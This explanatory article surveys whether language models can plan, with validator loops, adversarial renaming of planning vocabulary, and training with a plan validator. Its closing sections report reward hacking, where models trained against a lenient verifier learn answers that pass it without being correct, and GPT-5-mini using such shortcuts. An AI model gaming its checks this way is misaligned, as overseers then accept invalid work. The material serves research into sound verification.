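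The planners need far less computing power. They typically solve a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. That hardware can serve many users at once, so comparing memory overstates what the model needs to produce one plan. Even so, Corrêa and colleagues say the planners use orders of magnitude less energy and running time, and they consider this difference decisive for practical use.

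### Can language models plan?

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification", for two main reasons. First, the models' scores collapsed when someone disguised the names in a problem, which suggested that the models were recalling similar plans from their training text. Second, real search takes longer on harder problems, but a language model spends a fixed amount of time on each token. If it has to answer yes or no straight away, it spends no longer on a very hard question than on an easy one.

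The first reason no longer holds for the best models. With every name replaced by a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks, almost as many as the best planner. That was 14 fewer than with the original names, so names still matter to it. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer, a drop of about a quarter. But a model that could only recall plans by their wording would have failed nearly all the tasks it had solved before, as GPT-4.1 did.

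The argument about computation is sound for a model that answers immediately, but reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer and can write more when a problem is harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the scrambled tasks than on the ordinary ones. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection in a footnote, saying that step-by-step prompts or training change the nature of the original prompt or training. Their group's later papers treat reasoning models as a separate category, "large reasoning models". *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1, and *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) added DeepSeek-R1.

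The 2024 claim is therefore defensible if it is limited to models that answer without reasoning first. But as worded it also covers reasoning models, since they too generate text one token at a time, and for them it is false. Corrêa and colleagues consider the question of whether language models can plan nearly settled, and would rather ask what to build with models that can.

The part of the 2024 position about guarantees has held up. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, or 32%. It may sometimes have run out of tokens before finishing, but when it produced an invalid plan, the plan would have looked much like a valid one. GPT-5's longest valid plan, for an elevator task, had 1,729 steps, which is impractical to check by hand. VAL can check it automatically, and a single check is enough to reject a bad plan, whether or not the model gets another attempt.

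Checking a plan matters more when the model acts on it straight away. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan first, while agents that acted one step at a time solved at most 40%. Acting step by step should never be a disadvantage in this test, because an agent can write a full plan and then carry it out. But the agents mostly acted without looking at the current state, and one illegal action ended the run. Stronger models would probably do better, but an illegal action in a real warehouse or hospital can't always be undone.

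### What another attempt could add

Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1 planned much better than earlier models but was expensive to run. Adding an external verifier improved its results further and guaranteed that any answer the system returned was correct. The verifier couldn't help o1 recognise problems with no solution, and the preview version identified only 27% of the unsolvable Blocksworld problems.

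The loop that Zhang and colleagues tested added 22 points to DeepSeek-R1's score in Mystery Blocksworld, but in ordinary Blocksworld the model already solved 99.1% of the problems without the loop. There the loop improved the quality of the plans somewhat more than the share of problems solved. In a separate breakdown, the share of problems it solved with a shortest possible plan rose from 91.3% to 97.2%.

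A loop also adds very few calls when the model nearly always succeeds, because it stops at the first plan that passes. At a success rate of 99.1%, fewer than one problem in a hundred needs a second round. Harder problems require more calls. Suppose someone had put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a ten-round loop on the 360 competition-style tasks. The first round would have taken 360 calls. If the model had never solved the 115 tasks it failed, the later rounds would have added another 1,035 calls, bringing the total to nearly four times that of single attempts.

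Some of those failures would probably have turned into successes. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 of the 45 Transport tasks with ordinary names and 34 of the same tasks with scrambled names, so it solved at least four with scrambled names that it failed with ordinary ones. Scrambling shouldn't make a task easier, so the most likely explanation is chance variation between attempts. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 39 with scrambled names. Corrêa and colleagues sampled from these models with little randomness, so repeating a prompt might produce less variation than changing all its names did.

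Nobody appears to have published a test of a validator loop on tasks this hard with a model this strong. A useful test would compare the loop with running a planner after the model's first attempt fails. For anyone who has the PDDL files, that is the obvious next step, because the planner Scorpion Maidu solved at least 34 of the tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed.

### Names chosen to mislead

Random strings are hard for a language model to read, but they aren't chosen to mislead it. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) looked for the names that would harm planning most. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to rename the actions, objects and facts in a planning task. They rewarded it whenever DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to plan with the new names, and gave it a bonus for names whose meaning was far from the original.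 The rest of the description stayed the same. A symbolic solver checked that every renamed task still had a solution.

They then tested the names on other models. The tasks were Blocksworld and two on a small grid, walking to a particular object and fetching a key to open a locked door. One of the methods they tested was a validator loop with up to three attempts. The table shows the percentage of 250 problems solved.

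| Task and model | Ordinary names, one attempt | Ordinary names, loop | Misleading names, one attempt | Misleading names, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 85 | 14 | 27 |
| Locked door, o4-mini | 93 | 100 | 16 | 32 |
| Walk to object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 100 | 29 | 74 |
| Walk to object, o4-mini | 100 | 100 | 60 | 76 |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 92 | 33 | 76 |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92 | 96 | 40 | 44 |

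Obadinma and Zhu say that the attack can reduce performance by more than 70%, even for robust planning frameworks. That figure describes the worst cases. The validator loop lost between 17% and 68% of its successes, depending on the task and model. On average, it scored about 3 points higher than a single attempt with ordinary names and about 23 points higher with misleading ones, so the loop helped most where the models planned badly.

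The extra attempts could account for much of that help. If DeepSeek-R1 had a 33% chance on each of three independent attempts at every Blocksworld problem, it would solve 70% of them, close to the 76% in the table. For the locked door, the same calculation gives 36%, which is more than the loop achieved. The experiment didn't test three attempts without feedback, so the results don't show whether the models used the validator's feedback.

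Another framework in the test, called LLMFP, translates the task into an optimisation problem and writes code to solve it. DeepSeek-R1's score with this method fell from 98% to 3% on the locked door task. Names don't affect the solver, but the language model has to read the description and write the translation, and misleading names can lead it to make mistakes there. The size of the drop varies a great deal. With o4-mini, the method's score fell only from 95% to 67% on the task of walking to an object.

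When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to suggest an ordinary word for each name, it recovered most of the meanings, and it planned well once those words were in the task description. Without that step, it often stopped checking itself. On the walking task, its reasoning contained an average of 61 expressions of self-correction, such as "wait", with the original names, and about four when the misleading names had fooled it.

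As a simple precaution, a program can replace the names before the model reads the task and restore the originals in the finished plan. If nobody knows what the names mean, the model can make a first guess at their meanings. The problem can arise without an attacker, since plenty of old software uses names that mislead newcomers. Even using random English words as names cut DeepSeek-R1's single-attempt Blocksworld score from 89% to 56%. Both main models date from 2025, and Obadinma and Zhu didn't test Gemini 3.1 Pro, which handled random strings much better than DeepSeek-R1 did.

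### Choosing a method

The prompt is the easiest thing to change, but elaborate prompts are a poor substitute for a validator. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* compares six prompting strategies. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or a preliminary outline raised success by up to 20 points for three of the four models, but none of the gains was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The heavier strategies used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request, with no clear benefit.

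The more serious alternatives differ mainly in what someone has to supply and how often the language model has to run:

| Method | What someone has to supply | When the language model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | A complete formal model | Never |
| Translation to a solver | A description of the task that the model can formalise | Once or more per problem, before the search |
| Model-written heuristic | A formal model or simulator, and some practice tasks | A few times per domain |
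| Validator loop | Checks for a finished plan | Once per attempt |

Classical planners are the best first choice when a correct PDDL file already exists. They need little compute, and some can find a shortest plan or prove that there is no plan. A language model is worth trying on tasks the planner can't solve in time, with VAL checking its plans. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, this approach would have helped most with the sandwich tasks.

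Translation makes sense when the task is described in ordinary language but its rules fit a planner's notation. Its advantage grows with the length of the plan. The PDDL file for a Tower of Hanoi with ten discs is only slightly longer than the one for three discs, but the plan grows from seven moves to 1,023, and a language model that writes the plan itself has to get every move right. La Malfa and colleagues' translation system solved 91% of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size, while GPT-5-mini alone solved 73%. Translation also beat direct planning in tests by Laule and colleagues, where some plans had as many as 557 steps and the planner had only a minute to find each one.

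How much translation helps depends on the model. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gain was close to zero on most of the tasks that La Malfa and colleagues tried. Translation can also lead to a plan that is valid for the wrong problem, a risk that a loop with a trusted validator avoids.

If the same kind of problem keeps coming up, it is better to have the model write part of the search program, the heuristic that guides it. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025) does this in Python. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) uses Rust for both the heuristic and the task, so it can include problems that are awkward to express in PDDL. An ordinary search algorithm then finds the plan without calling the language model again. On several benchmarks with numerical quantities, the results matched those of the best specialised planners. People can also read and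 test the heuristic before they use it, which they can't do with a model's next answer.

Planning a thousand deliveries directly would take at least a thousand calls to the model, while writing a heuristic might take only a handful, plus ordinary computing time for the searches. For a single delivery, writing a heuristic first would be wasted effort.

A validator loop is the better choice when people can check a plan but have no program that can find one. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of automatic programming, which never had a ready-made solver and so has relied on generating programs and testing them. Travel planning, which mixes rules and preferences, is similar. The model also has to be reasonably good at the task already. If it succeeds on 30% of attempts, a few more rounds are likely to produce a valid plan, but if it succeeds on only 1%, there is about a 60% chance that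 50 independent attempts would all fail.

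## Can the validator train the model as well as check it?

Training can raise a model's low success rate, and a validator is useful for this because it can check thousands of plans without anyone reading them. Developers can train the model on the plans the validator accepts, train it on the validator's error reports, or use the verdicts as rewards.

### Keeping the plans that pass

Filtering is the simplest method. A planner or a language model produces many plans, and the validator throws out the invalid ones. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rest, adjusting its weights to make those plans more probable. The remaining plans are only as reliable as the validator, so *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) recommends reporting the verifier's version and known failure modes along with any claim that the data are correct.

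Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, built a filtered set of this kind. The classical planner Probe solved generated problems from ten competition domains, and VAL checked every solution, which gave 40,000 examples. After training on the data for three passes, Qwen3 1.7B, a very small open model, solved 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same domains.

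That skill depended heavily on how the examples looked. A copy trained on problems with arbitrary symbols for names scored 71.4% overall, and its score in the Maintenance domain fell from 98% to 0%. Another copy, trained on plans without timestamps and brackets, scored 4% in Blocksworld instead of 90%. Single-domain scores were unstable, though. Even with the standard format, the Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% to 90% over the three passes.

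*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reason for this kind of dependence. It treats planning as finding a path through a network of states, and assumes that the model chooses each step based only on the current state and the goal. The model that best fits the training examples then chooses each step as often as they do, so if 70% of the examples with a given state and goal continue with the same step, the model chooses that step 70% of the time. When a state and goal never occur together in the examples, the theory allows the model to choose any step.

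### Teaching from error reports

Filtering discards a plan with one bad step just as it discards complete nonsense. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) also uses the failed plans. Its method, PDDL-Instruct, first trains a model on valid and invalid plans with an explanation of each step. The model then writes its own plans, including the state before and after every action. VAL checks each step, and its reports feed into further training for up to 10 or 15 rounds.

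Suppose the model stacks A on B and writes a state in which B is still clear. That one wrong fact adds 1 to the step's loss, the number that training tries to reduce. If the model then picks up B, VAL reports an unmet precondition, which adds 0.1 to the next step's loss. A separate loss covers the whole plan, and part of it trains the model to predict VAL's verdict. Learning to judge plans may itself improve planning. On general reasoning tasks, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* found that rewarding a model only for judging its own solutions correctly made it about as good at solving problems as standard training did.

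Verma and colleagues used 100 test problems in each domain and gave no VAL feedback during testing. The table shows the percentage solved. Training that included VAL feedback used up to 15 rounds of it.

| Model and domain | Untrained | Explanations only | VAL reports only | Both, brief reports | Both, detailed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Blocksworld | 28 | 78 | 72 | 89 | 94 |
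| Llama 3 8B, Mystery | 1 | 32 | 17 | 49 | 64 |
| Llama 3 8B, Logistics | 11 | 23 | 45 | 72 | 79 |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 35 | 41 | 76 | 84 | 91 |
| GPT-4, Mystery | 3 | 17 | 19 | 44 | 59 |
| GPT-4, Logistics | 6 | 27 | 51 | 69 | 78 |

Detailed reports beat brief ones in every row. A single gap of five problems in a hundred could be chance, but six gaps in the same direction probably aren't. The paper calls the brief reports "binary", but its sample prompt also names the action that failed, so a true pass-or-fail verdict might have done worse. The detailed sample adds the missing fact, VAL's repair advice and an explanation of every step.

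The largest gap, 15 points for both models, is in Mystery Blocksworld. When Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 objections at run time, more detailed objections didn't help at all in that domain. With repeated training, a model may learn what "pain object" implies for its next step, which it couldn't work out from a single prompt, but neither experiment tests this.

The training prompts that Verma and colleagues print are for Blocksworld, which is also one of the test domains they describe as unseen. The results therefore show that the method works on new problems, but they are weak evidence that the skill carries over to new domains.

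One of the training prompts also contains a mistake. It correctly explains why a plan is invalid but then recommends picking up A, stacking it on B, picking up B and stacking it on C. The third step is illegal because A is on top of B, the same error as in the second draft of the three-block example. Running VAL on the recommended plan would have caught the error.

### One update with a reward

A training program can't calculate directly from VAL's verdict which way to adjust the model's weights, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the verdict the same. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling several plans, scoring them and making the better ones more probable.

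Belcamino and colleagues used a common version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each problem, the model wrote three plans. A valid plan earned 1, a plan that ran but missed the goal earned 0.1, an unmet precondition brought a penalty of 0.1, and a syntax error earned 0. The table applies these rewards to three plans for the three-block puzzle, in which C starts on A.

| Plan | VAL's finding | Reward | Advantage |
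|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C | Step 1 has an unmet precondition | −0.1 | −0.91 |
| Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B | Runs, but B is not on C | 0.1 | −0.49 |
| Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B | Valid | 1 | 1.39 |

The *advantage* measures how much better a plan did than the others in its group. GRPO usually computes it by subtracting the group's average reward (0.33 here) from the plan's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation (0.48). Training then raises the probability of every piece of text in the valid plan and lowers the probability of the text in the other two.

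The last two plans both begin by moving C to the table. The failed plan pushes the probability of that opening down by 0.49 and the valid plan pushes it up by 1.39, so the probability rises overall. The plans differ at step 3, where "pick up B" becomes more probable and "pick up A" less probable. VAL did not identify step 3 as the mistake, and no one supplied a correct plan to copy.

When all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This is a serious obstacle for a model that almost never succeeds. Belcamino and colleagues therefore started with a model already trained for one pass on the filtered examples.

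The reward scheme can also favour an unreadable plan over a readable but invalid one. If two plans have unmet preconditions and the third is unreadable, the rewards are −0.1, −0.1 and 0, and the unreadable plan gets an advantage of 1.41. The update would favour it about as strongly as the earlier update favoured the valid plan. This probably did little harm, since the trained model's syntax was correct in the plans the researchers inspected.

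Wang and colleagues prove that if a valid plan earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, a basic reward update is the same as filtering the model's latest plans for valid ones and fine-tuning on those. The proof assumes no extra term to keep the model close to its starting point. The benefit of training with rewards comes from producing new plans throughout training, because an improving model finds solutions that were missing from the original examples.

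The same process makes the model's answers less varied, and Wang and colleagues found that variety kept shrinking even after the model solved every training problem. This could hurt a validator loop. Suppose an untrained model has a 40% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the trained one always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. Training has doubled the success rate for one attempt, but after ten attempts the untrained model has solved about 99% of the problems and the trained one still only 80%. A term in the training objective that keeps the model close to its starting point preserves some variety but sometimes lowers accuracy.

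### What the reward changed

Belcamino and colleagues used the compact format, without timestamps or brackets, for the reward training, so the fairest comparison is with the model that learned from examples in the same format. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Domain | Examples, standard format | Examples, compact format | Reward, compact format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 4 | 92 |
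| Satellite | 16 | 16 | 34 |
| Parking | 56 | 62 | 14 |
| Average of all ten | 82.9 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Two unseen domains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward seems to add about six points on average, all of them from Blocksworld. Over the other nine domains, the reward-trained model averaged 76.6% and the example-trained one 79.8%. Training with the reward raised the starting model from 51.9% to 80.1% in half a pass through the data, although a full pass took about five times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It also doesn't require a planner to solve every training problem in advance.

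None of the models solved any of the 500 problems from the two unseen domains, Rover and Briefcase. The plans that the researchers inspected had correct syntax and fairly few unmet preconditions, but they went in circles or wandered. Models that never received a reward produced the same kind of plans, so the reward of 0.1 for plans that ran without reaching the goal does not by itself explain this.

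Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) had also found that models fine-tuned on planning examples alone did poorly on problems unlike those in training. Belcamino and colleagues tested one very small model trained on ten domains, and a larger model or more domains might change their result. Their result also doesn't cover frontier models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved some of the rover tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' tests.

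### Have reasoning models absorbed a validator?

Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, see the training of models such as DeepSeek-R1 as a form of LLM-Modulo done in advance. The model proposes answers, a verifier identifies the correct ones, and training makes similar answers more probable. They say this serves to "partially compile the verification signal into generation". They conclude that reasoning models generate correct candidates more often but still need an external check.

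The description of the training is hard to dispute, and the theorem by Wang and colleagues supports it. Kambhampati's claim that the trained models still do something closer to retrieval than to reasoning is more contested. The evidence comes from small models that Kambhampati and colleagues trained on mazes, with the written steps of a search algorithm before each solution. Models trained on steps from a different maze did as well as those trained on the right steps, or better. Further training with a reward for the final answer improved the solutions even when the steps remained mostly invalid.

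Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this view in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He says OpenAI's model "is reasoning like a human would" and that some well-known failures came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He also considers it more productive to ask what the models can do than to argue about why. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) takes a different position. On that view, the verifier's signal mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already had.

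The maze experiments are good evidence against trusting a model's written reasoning, but they used small models, so they are weaker evidence about what a frontier model does internally. Success in a truly new domain would count more strongly against retrieval. Outsiders can't easily run that test, because the companies don't disclose which problems and verifiers they used in training.

### Is the validator still an independent check?

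Whichever view is right, training changes only the chance that a candidate is valid. Verma and colleagues' Llama model solves 94% of Blocksworld problems, but VAL still has to check each plan to find the 6% that are wrong. If the chance of a valid plan stayed the same from one attempt to the next, training would cut the average number of attempts from 3.6 to 1.1. Every accepted plan would be valid with or without the training.

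A sound validator with a correct domain model remains a good check on a language model that it helped to train, because the language model can't learn to get invalid plans past it. Suppose instead that the validator has gaps and passes 5% of wrong plans, and that training raises the share of right candidates from 30% to 90%. If it still passes 5% of wrong plans after training, the share of accepted plans that are right rises from 90% to 99%. But if the language model has learned to make only mistakes that pass, the validator accepts every plan, and the share stays at 90%.

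*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can have this effect, though in logic puzzles rather than in planning. The model has to find a rule that determines which trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A lenient verifier checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains also passes. A strict verifier renames the trains and cars first, so the list fails but a real rule still passes.

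The researchers trained two copies of a model, one with the lenient verifier and one with the strict verifier. The first copy increasingly gave answers that passed the lenient check but failed the strict one, while the share of such answers from the second stayed near zero. Among models that had already been trained, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never used such shortcuts, while GPT-5-mini used 0, 32 and 84 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Those models differ in many ways, so the controlled training is better evidence of the verifier's effect.

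A comparable gap in planning would be the Blocksworld file that omits the requirement for a clear block. With that file, VAL gives the impossible four-step plan the same reward as the correct six-step one. A model might seldom propose the impossible plan before training, but training with this reward could make it do so regularly, and VAL would accept the plan again if the same file were used to check the trained model's output.

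Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts. In one, training works despite a verifier's errors, and any exploitation of them comes from the original model. In the other, training amplifies even a small amount of exploitation. Both could be right for different kinds of error, since a model can learn to exploit consistent errors but can't learn to predict random ones.

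Nobody appears to have measured the effect in planning. Verma and colleagues trained and tested with VAL, as did Belcamino and colleagues, so their scores couldn't reveal a gap in the domain files that affected both training and testing. The risk is greater when a language model writes the files. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), a model is rewarded when a planner can solve the PDDL the model wrote, and the main score uses the same test. A file that leaves out an awkward precondition could earn the reward and still count as a success in the score. In *Self-CriTeach*, a language model writes planning domains that supply both training plans and reward signals, so one wrong rule could affect both.

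The model's own judgment is not a good substitute for the validator's. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that reasoning training made two families of Qwen models accept more wrong answers when they checked their own work, although it made checking across model families more useful.

Developers can look for gaps in the verifier before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing it, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. To test a domain file, developers could use valid plans with steps removed or swapped, although someone has to know which altered plans should fail. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that records from the training run provide no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and instead uses outside audits of some answers to correct the training. In planning, an auditor could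 check a sample of accepted plans against a second domain file that was not used in training.
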